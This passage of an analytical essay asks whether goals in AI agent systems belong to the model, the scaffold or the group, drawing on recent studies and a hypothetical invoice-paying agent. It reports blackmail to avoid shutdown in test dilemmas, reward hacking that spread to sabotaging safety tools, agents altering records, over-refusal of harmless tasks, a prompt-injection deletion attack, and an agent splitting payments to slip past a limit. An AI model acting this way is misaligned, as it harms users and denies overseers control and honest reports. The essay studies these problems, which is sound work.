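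Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models already learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Those norms are still in the weights after the text of the rules disappears, but the spending limit was only in the text.

Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in one of 15 trials when it read its own summaries, and in eight of 15 when it read summaries by a DeepSeek model. GLM's weights were the same in both cases, but an engineer who saw only its actions might conclude that it had become less obedient. Chen asked for very short summaries, so the rates may be lower in practice. Rules did not lapse at all when they were in a system prompt that the scaffold preserved.

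Persistent memory can counteract such losses. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes stored high-level goals as a remedy for agents that choose sensible-looking steps but lose sight of the overall objective. But memory can also preserve aims that people thought they had removed. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a researcher edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the old description. The agent's text stayed almost as far from the original as before the restoration. The paper plausibly attributes this to the memories, but the experiment compared wording and topics, which can change without any change of aim. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a later session can even take up an aim from memory that nobody gave it.

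### Stopping and trying again

The scaffold supplies some of an agent's persistence, as the retry loop did for the coin. This also happens with ordinary coding agents, though less obviously.

Every model response has a maximum length. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B hit that limit in 52 trials in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, which prompted it to continue. The open-source scaffold OpenCode instead ended 34 trials at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Overall, the model solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the two other scaffolds. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance, so the cut-off responses probably explain only part of the gap. An observer might think the agent gave up more easily in OpenCode because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue after cutting it off.

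Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, argue that how an agent fails is a property of its scaffold. They ran two models in three scaffolds and sorted the failures into six categories. Both models tended to submit wrong solutions or run out of turns in the OpenHands scaffold, but in Goose they more often stopped when stuck, without submitting a wrong solution.

OpenHands' counts differ clearly from the others'. The evidence that OpenCode characteristically idles until time runs out is weaker, because its most common type of failure was the same as Goose's, and it couldn't run out of turns because it had no turn limit. Still, the OpenHands result is a reason not to infer a model's determination, or lack of it, from its behavior in one scaffold.

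### Same model, different scaffold

Replacing an agent's scaffold often changes its coding ability little, which suggests that the scaffold contributes little to that ability. Vats and Golev gave each combination of model and scaffold the same 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates in different scaffolds were at most 8 percentage points apart. Token use varied far more. The model Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many.

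Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold twice, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold changed the result of 13% of the tasks at the median, and so did running the agent again with the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the result of 26%. After a change of scaffold, the agents also edited nearly the same files as they did in a rerun.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern as shares of variance. Over 642 programming tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Some tasks are so much harder than others that every other share looks small, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean that the choice of model or scaffold hardly matters.

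Every agent in these studies had the same goal, to make a program pass its tests, so the studies measured how well different combinations of model and scaffold achieved it. A scaffold that has no effect on success could still determine what an agent pursues when its instructions are vague or conflict.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, comes a little closer by measuring conduct. The study tested six models on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and when to refuse a request. Each model answered in four configurations:

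- directly, with no scaffold;
- in a loop with a few simple tools;
- with a second copy of the model criticising the first answer;
- by "map-reduce", which splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the configuration explained 0.5% of the variation, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The loop and the critic each lowered the overall safety score by less than one point, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

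However, map-reduce had almost no average effect on sycophancy (a change of 0.4 points across the five models with usable data), because models moved in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% of map-reduce answers, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras suggests a possible reason. In half of its map-reduce answers, Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the smaller questions it wrote for itself. Llama mentioned them in only about a quarter of its answers. Opus resisted agreeing with the user much less often when it included these mentions. That analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that the mentions caused the agreement.

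These results don't show that map-reduce gave Opus a goal of pleasing people. A model that agrees with a user in one answer wouldn't necessarily try new ways to win approval if the usual ones failed. Some of the scaffold's effect on the other benchmarks also arose because the questions were multiple-choice and most of the separate calls never received the options. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama.

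### Why there may be no share for each part

The sycophancy result is an example of an interaction, where the effect of changing one thing depends on another. Suppose, for example, that a company tries two models in two scaffolds and records the share of invoices each combination pays on time. One scaffold summarises the context after every invoice, and the other keeps the full record. Model A copies its own past mistakes, so it does better without the full record. Model B makes few mistakes but needs the details that the summaries omit.

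| | Summarising scaffold | Full-record scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Changing either the model or the scaffold alone moves the result by 40 points, and every combination scores 20 points above or below the 70% average. Reporting only the averages would suggest that neither choice matters, because both models and both scaffolds average 70%.

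Suppose the company starts with model A in the summarising scaffold, at 90%. Changing only the model lowers performance by 40 points, as does changing only the scaffold. Changing both gives 90% again, whereas if each part contributed separately, performance would fall by 80 points to 10%. The good performance comes from the match between model and scaffold, so we can't divide it into an amount due to each.

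Dividing the effect between the model and the scaffold would make sense if the two didn't interact. If the figures were 90% and 70% for model A, and 70% and 50% for model B, the full-record scaffold would lower the figure by 20 points with either model. Changing both the model and the scaffold would lower it by 40 points, the sum of the separate changes.

Even an average effect depends on which combinations people use. If three quarters of the company's offices ran model A in both scaffolds, the summarising scaffold would average 80% and the full-record scaffold 60%. The scaffold would now seem to make a 20-point difference, although the results for the four combinations had not changed. Reported shares of variance also depend on the mix of combinations, as does the finding that on Moltbook, personality files had more effect than models.

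Real interactions are rarely so symmetrical. In Gringras's study, the average sycophancy score across Opus and Llama was 30% without a scaffold and 31% with map-reduce, but the two models' averages were far apart. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored below the other scaffolds with one model but, with another model on a different set of tasks, beat one of them by 14 points. We can still say how replacing the scaffold would affect a particular model, but the effect may differ for another model, which matters to anyone who tests one combination of model and scaffold and uses another.

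We can still find out what agents are trying to do when there is an interaction in how *well* they pay. If a new instruction makes all four combinations delay payments, some more reliably than others, the content of the aim comes from the prompt in all four, even though we can't attribute a specific percentage of their success to the prompt.

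## Can a system of models, tools and people have goals that none of its parts has?

The invoice agent works for a manager, relies on stored notes and may deal with other agents. Philosophers have two well-known arguments for attributing mental states to a wider system like this. The first uses the example of a man with a notebook to support the claim that a mind can extend into the things a person uses. The second is based on a committee, and its conclusion is that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Both arguments were originally about people, so we have to check which steps still hold when most of the parts are software.

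### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the first argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and goes too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook does the same job for him that a stored memory does for her.

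They rely on the parity principle, which says that a process we would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside. They count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he nearly always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts its entries without checking them, and accepted each one when he wrote it. Not every library book meets these conditions for its reader.

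The Leeds agent's memory file meets most of these conditions. The scaffold loads it at the start of each session, and the agent wrote the notes itself and usually acts on them without checking. If training had given the model a tendency to pay small suppliers first, we would count that as one of the agent's aims. The note has the same effect on payments, so by the parity principle we should count it too. The comparison with Otto's notebook is weaker when the scaffold loads only recent notes, since Otto can turn to any page.

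### Connected to a mind or part of one?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a thinking thing is different from being part of it. A mathematician's pencil affects a calculation at every step but doesn't do arithmetic. Similarly, the memory file affects the agent's payments, but so do the bank's computers, which aren't part of the agent. Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them.

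Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that a part only has to play the right role in a whole that does. This seems a good answer to the pencil example, since the pencil, unlike the memory file, doesn't store anything that its user later retrieves and acts on. The point about meaning is harder to apply to AI. The words in the file get their meaning from human convention, but a critic could say the same of the model, which learned its words from human text. The agent would then have no mind for the file to extend.

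Kirchhoff (2015), in *Extended cognition and the causal-constitutive fallacy*, replies differently, by rejecting the usual view that a thing's parts at a given moment must all be present at that moment. Kirchhoff argues that the parts of a distributed cognitive process make it up over time. A song's second verse is part of the song even while the singer is on the first, and looking something up in a notebook could be part of remembering in the same way. But this doesn't settle which contributors count as parts, because the bank's computers also contribute over time. We still need Clark's point about roles.

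Even if the argument works, it may not show that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. Otto wanted to see the exhibition before he opened the notebook, which supplied only the address. Clark and Chalmers do suggest that a regular waiter could store a diner's beliefs about favourite meals, and perhaps even desires, and that an accountant could store someone's beliefs. If the invoice agent were the manager's "accountant", its aim of paying on time would be the manager's own aim, stored in the agent.

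The manager probably doesn't trust the agent enough to meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting it as part of the manager's mind. A manager who reads the agent's reports and questions the large payments treats it more like a colleague than a memory. If the manager stopped checking, the conditions would be closer to being met, and, oddly, less supervision would make the software more a part of the manager's mind.

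The argument supports only a modest kind of emergence. A note in a file and a trained tendency can play the same role, so the goal is a pattern that different materials can realise. This fits Wilson's Weak emergence, and the goal requires no powers beyond those of the model, the scaffold and the file.

### Three reviewers and one invoice

The second argument comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set it out at length in *Group Agency* (2011). It begins with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a company uses three AI agents to review invoices, and all three accept the rule that an invoice should be approved only if it is valid and within budget.

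| | Is it valid? | Is it in budget? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group holds, by two votes to one each time, that the invoice is valid, that it is in budget, and that the company shouldn't approve it. These majority views are inconsistent even though each reviewer's own views are consistent.

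The company can avoid this by having the reviewers vote only on the two conditions and having the scaffold derive the conclusion from those votes. The system then approves an invoice that two of the three reviewers would reject. If the reviewers vote only on the conclusion, the system rejects the invoice, but no reason for rejecting it has majority support.

With a third condition, the system can approve an invoice that *no* reviewer would approve. Suppose the supplier must also have delivered the goods. Reviewer 1 votes no on delivery, reviewer 2 votes no on budget, and reviewer 3 votes no on validity. Each votes yes on the other two conditions. All three would reject the invoice, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the scaffold approves it.

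List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives every member equal weight and settles each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a judgement that doesn't match what its members think on that question. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can have a mind of its own, in the sense that we can't always work out its view on a question from its members' views on that question alone.

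An approval is a judgement, however, and a goal requires more. Suppose the scaffold adds every approved invoice to a list and keeps trying to pay each one. When the bank rejects the first transfer, the system corrects the account number and tries again. It is working to pay an invoice that all three reviewers would have stopped. None of the three models has the goal of paying it, but an interpretationist would say that the agent system does, and a representationalist could point to the entry on the list as the system's representation of that goal.

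But the scaffold contains the rule for combining votes and the instruction to pay whatever passes, so it isn't neutral. If we changed the rule so that the reviewers voted on the conclusion, the same three models with the same opinions would reject the invoice. None of the *reviewers* has the goal of paying the invoice, but anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work it out in a few seconds, so it doesn't meet Bedau's definition, which requires it to be hard to predict. It does fit Wilson's Weak emergence, because many combinations of votes lead to the same approval. List and Pettit themselves deny that group agents involve any mysterious force, since a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised.

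### A goal that neither part pursues

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test for whether a group is a collective agent. The test compares a detailed causal model of several agents with a simpler model that treats some of them as one. The simpler model is acceptable if it correctly predicts the effects of any intervention on the detailed one. The group counts as a collective agent if, in addition, the combined agent in the simpler model responds rationally to changes in its situation, for the sake of some outcome.

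Their clearest example is the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues described both as two agents and as one. The actor seeks high predictions from the critic, and the critic seeks accurate predictions. Neither is trying to get a high reward, but if the critic predicts well, the action it rates highest has the highest reward, so together they act as if they were seeking reward. For a simple version with one decision, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-seeking agent correctly predicts what the pair does, including when someone changes how actions lead to rewards.

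In an invoice system, one model could propose payment schedules and try to get high scores from a second model, which tries only to predict how satisfied suppliers will be. If suppliers begin to care more about partial payments than about dates, the second model revises its predictions and the first changes its schedules. Together the models adapt to keep suppliers satisfied, though neither is trying to satisfy them.

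This is the best case for saying that a system can have a goal none of its parts has. The second model supplies the goal's content, because it predicts satisfaction, and the first drives the pair towards whatever scores highly. How the two models work together fully explains the pair's goal, so we don't need ontological emergence to account for it.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group is a collective agent only in a trivial sense if none of its parts would change its decision rule in response to changes elsewhere. The sense is trivial because we can describe anything, even a rock, as pursuing an outcome that it values equally in every situation. So a group of fixed rules can produce complicated results without adapting to anything. This result may not apply to a group of language models, since a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour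 after reading about a change.

How a group makes decisions also affects whether it acts like one agent. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with the prediction that pollution levels would stay the same.

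- Under a rule that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 95%.
- When each country adopted the median of its citizens' choices, the error fell by 89%.
- When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% *higher* than if the researchers had predicted no change.

The simulation was meant as an illustration and makes simple assumptions. It also shows why predicting a group well as a single agent isn't enough to establish that the group has a goal none of its members has. A country that follows its median citizen is easy to predict this way, but its aim is close to that citizen's own.

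### When the parts of agency are separate

We usually think of an agent as one thing that wants something, knows its situation, makes plans and acts on them. A human has all of these abilities, but an organisation can divide them among its parts. A patient might supply the goal while a doctor makes the diagnosis and plan. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died.

The invoice system divides agency in a similar way. The goal is in the system prompt and the manager's instructions. The model does most of the planning, the database and the memory file supply knowledge of the situation, and the payment tool acts. A planner doesn't have to share the goal it plans for, just as a locksmith can work out how to break into your house without wanting to rob you. It makes little sense to look for one part that has the goal in the way a person would, with the desire, the knowledge and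 the ability to act.

We can still trace the goal to the line in the system prompt, but a planner can also add its own aims. A planner model that favours large suppliers might offer the manager three schedules that all pay Harlow first. The manager would still aim to pay everyone on time, but the system would also favour Harlow, and we could trace that preference to the planner.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that studying models one at a time underestimates what such systems can do. It says a system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. All three come in degrees, and the paper's main claim is that a system can have more of them than any of its parts. A model that can't check its own answers could check them with a tool that runs experiments. Agents that report how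 confident they are could correct one another's mistakes.

These are plausible ways for *abilities* to emerge, though the paper mostly supports them with analogies from psychology and neuroscience. Functional agency also concerns how a system reaches an objective someone else has set, so a gain in it doesn't by itself mean the system has a new goal.

The paper's discussion of subgoals is more relevant here. When one agent assigns part of a task to another, it sets the second agent's goal. The pair then has some freedom to choose goals, even if each agent alone could choose only how to reach a goal it was given. As the chain gets longer, the person's original request constrains each new subgoal less. For example, a manager asks for this week's invoices to be cleared. A planning agent finds that one is blocked and tells a second agent to get the block removed. The second agent tells a third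 to persuade the approver, although the manager never asked anyone to put pressure on the approver.

However, at least one of the parts does have this goal, since the second agent wrote it down and the third is pursuing it. No person set the goal, which may matter a great deal for deciding who should have prevented it, but that doesn't make it a goal that only the whole system has.

### Groups with a bias their members lack

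Experiments with groups of language models provide the most direct evidence that a group can behave in a way its members don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds, but not the fact that the agent belonged to a group.

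The researchers tested three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the whole group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference when they chose without any history.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and looked at how one of the Llama models chose after different histories.

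1. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from a coin toss in 10,000 trials.
2. After one round, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't. Averaged over the equally likely histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, which is still close to even.
3. After two rounds, the average rose to 56.3%.

The preference for M arose because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen it 85% of the time. As more agents chose M, others had more successful rounds with it, and the group settled on it.

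So the individual models were biased, but only after certain histories. A test without any history couldn't reveal this bias. This closely resembles the collapse objection to ontological emergence, according to which a supposedly new power of the whole is a disposition its parts had all along.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two other doubts in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They say that the program's rule for updating agents after a match makes agreement almost automatic, and that the models may have read about such games in training. When they questioned 14 models about a description of the game, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy.

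Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that different pairs first agree on different letters, so an agent that stuck to its first success would make agreement across the group harder. They also asked models whether the game was against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Their strongest argument is about the bias, since a model that recognises the game still cannot know from the literature that M should beat Q. Whether the models learned their strategy from papers about such games or from something else also matters little for locating the source of the behaviour, because either way the strategy is in their weights.

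### The size of the group

A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used pairs of words more sensitive than letters, such as "her" and "his". Groups of 24 sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes developed one where single agents were neutral, and sometimes reversed it. With no history, Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

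Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few lucky early matches could decide the result in a small group, but chance effects tended to cancel out in larger ones.

Opinions can spread in a similar way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to adopt an opinion as more of the group holds it. Two numbers, the strength of the majority's pull and the strength of the agent's own leaning, describe the results well. Across groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed about the same or grew with size, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less in larger groups. A large group could therefore stay with an opinion that its members wouldn't choose alone.

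Discussion can also change models' moral judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Flint and colleagues had groups of three models discuss moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflect privately. The researchers report that the groups' judgements were more utilitarian than those of single models, meaning the groups were more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater overall benefit.

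### A collective effect or a collective goal?

None of these results establishes a collective goal, because a group can produce an effect without pursuing it. In a traffic jam, each driver brakes a little to avoid the car in front, and together they bring the whole road to a halt, which nobody wanted. The jam can last for hours while individual cars come and go, but if the council opens another lane, nothing adjusts to keep the traffic stopped.

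The naming game is a harder case than a traffic jam because the groups resisted disturbance. After a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change the convention, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of one Llama model switched from the weaker letter to the stronger one without any such agents. So these groups tended to reach the same outcome from different starting points and to keep to it when disturbed, which is most of what the minimal definition of a goal requires.

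But a marble in a bowl also meets these requirements. The researchers describe a strong convention as having a larger and deeper "basin of attraction", the mathematical version of a bowl. The equations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* come from the physics of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours, and we can predict that a magnet will stay magnetised without attributing a goal to it.

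An experiment could test whether the group itself has the goal of using M. Suppose we changed the scoring so that agents lost points for matching on M and gained points for matching on anything else. If the group had that goal, it should look for a way to keep using M. I expect the agents would instead drop M as soon as they noticed their scores falling, because each one is trying to earn points and M was only a means to that. Nobody has reported running this version of the game.

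Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. They associate agency with capacities such as directing resources towards goals and learning when results differ from expectations. The naming-game groups can do neither as a group, because no agent tracks how widely the others agree, and nothing in the scaffold responds if agreement falls.

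Suppose one agent in a group of invoice agents monitors late payments across all offices and moves work from busy agents to idle ones. If an agent crashes, the others take over its invoices, and if a bank closes, they find another. That group would have the goal of paying on time in a much stronger sense. It would probably also have a part that represents the goal, such as the monitor's instructions, so the goal wouldn't belong only to the group as a whole. The actor-critic system shows that a group can have a goal without such a part, but groups that reliably achieve something are usually built with one.

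### Does working together over time create new powers?

Kirchhoff's *In search of ontological emergence* makes a stronger claim than either of the two philosophical arguments. Kirchhoff argues that in self-organising systems whose parts keep changing one another, including distributed cognitive systems, emergent properties develop over time and have causal capacities that don't reduce to those of the parts. Kirchhoff also argues that these systems don't fit most accounts of emergence, which hold that the state of the parts at a given moment fixes the properties of the whole at that moment.

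We can easily accept that explaining a system's behavior may require knowing its history. Suppose the manager begins by checking every payment. The agent is reliable, so the manager checks less. The agent notes that nobody objects when it pays early, and after six months the company pays everyone on the day the invoice arrives. Neither the manager nor the agent set out to do this. Observing the office for one afternoon wouldn't explain the policy, because we would need to know how the manager and the agent had responded to each other.

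It doesn't follow that the pair has new causal capacities. To show that, we would need to know how each part responds to every possible history, and then find that the whole does something those responses don't explain. Flint and colleagues came close to running this test for groups of models. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five rounds can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers put each history into a prompt, recorded how likely a single model was to choose each word, and used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real models.

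The naming game has the features that Kirchhoff emphasises. The agents change one another, small differences grow, and the result depends on what happened earlier. Yet a table of one model's choices was enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. The researchers wrote the histories in that table themselves, and the model didn't need to be in a group to respond to them. This counts against the reply a defender might make, that the table already includes the group's influence because it covers histories that arise from interaction.

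For large groups, the researchers could predict which word would win without simulating each agent, using equations for the share of agents with each history. This makes the bias less emergent in Bedau's sense than it first appears, because his definition requires that no such shortcut exists.

One experiment with two words can't refute Kirchhoff's claim about all distributed cognitive systems, especially those that include people. Nobody can write down how a manager would respond to everything that could happen in six months at work. People also change in lasting ways. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes research by Mitelut and colleagues on "agency loss", in which an AI system correctly follows what its users want but makes them more predictable and more dependent on it. A manager who has relied on the agent for a year might no longer have firm views about when to pay suppliers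 and might accept whatever schedule it proposes. The company's policy would then have changed without anyone choosing to change it. But this could happen through ordinary habit and trust, so it gives no reason to think the manager and the agent have acquired a power that neither had before.

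## What should be aligned: the model, the scaffold or the whole system?

Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice for £4,000. The model's developer could train the model to be more suspicious. The company could change the scaffold to hold any payment to a new bank account. Or the manager could phone new suppliers before paying them for the first time. Any of these changes might have prevented the loss, but each has a different alignment target, meaning the thing whose goals or behaviour people are trying to make right.

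### Training the model's values

Developers who try to align the model itself aim to give it values that it will act on wherever it runs. Thousands of companies may use the same weights, and none of them has to do anything for the training to take effect. But the model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in its training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that carries over to different situations. They tested Anthropic's Claude models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

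The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar dilemmas, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about rules and honesty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant resisted in both sets, but it reasoned about its values more often in the new one. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%.

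A much smaller dataset worked even better. In its conversations, a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer without having to resist temptation, act or use a tool. Training on this dataset matched the best result from the artificial dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved the model's score on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, where training on the artificial dilemmas had not reduced misalignment.

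The subject of the conversations alone didn't produce the effect. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but together with the documents they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers usually do a lot of it.

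Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools. When given an unfamiliar agent task, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drawn on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs. In one test it misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Developers who train values may therefore be training them into one character, and the values may weaken when the model produces a different character.

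### When the training doesn't carry over

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between chat and agent work. They trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development, and it learned to cheat on them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to. After ordinary safety training in chat, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks.

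If the invoice agent's developer repaired a model this way and checked it by chatting, the repair would seem to have worked. More varied training can help. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to some of their chat training, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the user's request.

Training a model on the test itself can also hide problems that remain in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Much of the problem remained, but a developer who relied on the blackmail test would no longer have seen a sign of it.

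A model can also learn the wrong values from good examples. Suppose developers train the invoice agent's model on a thousand cases in which an assistant queries a suspicious invoice. The model might learn to protect the company from fraud or to avoid blame, since either goal would fit every case. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models on documents discussing a specification of their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

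Alignment training therefore seems to generalise unevenly. The results on advice and stories show that some of it carries over to situations far from the training, but other training may change behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Since the progress on blackmail, Anthropic has also published case studies of newer failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

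### Permissions outside the weights

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers are trying to align the wrong thing. They say that no amount of training can make an agent's actions safe, and that the safeguards belong outside the model.

1. When a chatbot writes something harmful, such as instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text. It is the same whoever asked, so a model can learn to recognise such text and refuse to write it.
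2. The harm of an action depends on something else. A command to delete user 7731 is harmless if the user authorised the deletion, and may be disastrous if the user didn't. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's document that the agent happened to read.
3. Neither the authority that the user granted nor the true source of an instruction is in the text the model sees.
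4. Training can therefore teach the model only to react to words that often accompany attacks.
5. The check has to happen where the action meets a record of what the user authorised, which is in the software around the model.

Li and Zhao write auth(*a*) for the authority an action *a* exercises and *A* for the set of permissions the user has granted. The action shows restraint if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, that is, if it uses only authority the user has granted. They call an action aligned if it shows restraint, accomplishes what the user intended and isn't under an attacker's control.

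A test that records only whether the model refused or complied can't measure restraint. Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one folder. One uses a tool limited to that folder, and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both get full marks because both complied with a harmless request.

Li and Zhao's remedy is the old security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the authority it needs for its task. The model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against the authority granted for the task, then allows the action, narrows it or asks a person. For the invoice agent, that authority might cover invoices from approved suppliers up to £5,000. The program would stop a £9,000 payment whatever reasons the model gave.

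In one experiment, training a model to resist attacks made it less safe. A web page or document told the agent to "demonstrate" a deletion feature on a real user account. The original model refused, but the version with defensive training obeyed in 78% of such attacks because the request contained none of the words it had learned to avoid. In another study, models without defensive training used no more authority than necessary on fewer than 15% of requests, even with no attacker present. Broad tools are often easier to call than narrow ones because they require fewer inputs.

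The third step of the argument is too strong. The scaffold can write the user's permissions into the context, and models often respect them there. In Chen's experiment, seven models never broke a company's rules while the full text was in their context. Li and Zhao's own example also counts against the claim that training can't help, since the original model refused the deletion using only its weights and the text. The argument does establish that a model can't reliably respect a limit it has no information about. An external check also still works after a summary has dropped the rule.

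### What a permitted agent can still do

Permissions are easy to write for a task like "pay invoices up to £5,000" but hard to write for one like "keep our suppliers happy". Li and Zhao list this difficulty among their open problems, along with how permissions should pass from an agent to the other agents it delegates to. If permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask about routine work, and the manager may start approving everything.

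Even perfect permissions leave the agent many choices. Suppose the invoice agent may pay any approved supplier, and the model tends to favour Harlow. It could pay Harlow first every week and leave the others until the last day. Each payment would be permitted. If the tendency were strong enough, the agent might get a £9,000 payment past the limit by splitting it into two payments of £4,500. The company could add a weekly limit for each supplier, but a capable model might find a way round that too.

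*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that limits on the interface remain useful for containing damage but "cannot substitute for model-level alignment". When developers train a model hard on results, it may learn to exploit gaps in the scaffold's checks instead of doing what people wanted.

Li and Zhao's definition of an aligned action supports this objection because it requires the action to accomplish what the user intended. A program that compares payments with permissions can't establish that. It can confirm that the agent was allowed to pay Harlow on Monday, but not that the manager wanted Harlow paid before everyone else.

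They also suggest that external checks are a reason to remove defensive training from models. That makes sense for training that causes an agent to refuse ordinary work. They cite a study in which models with this training failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. But the conclusion doesn't extend to the values that guide a model's choices among permitted actions, because nothing in the scaffold replaces those values.

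### Giving people the right jobs

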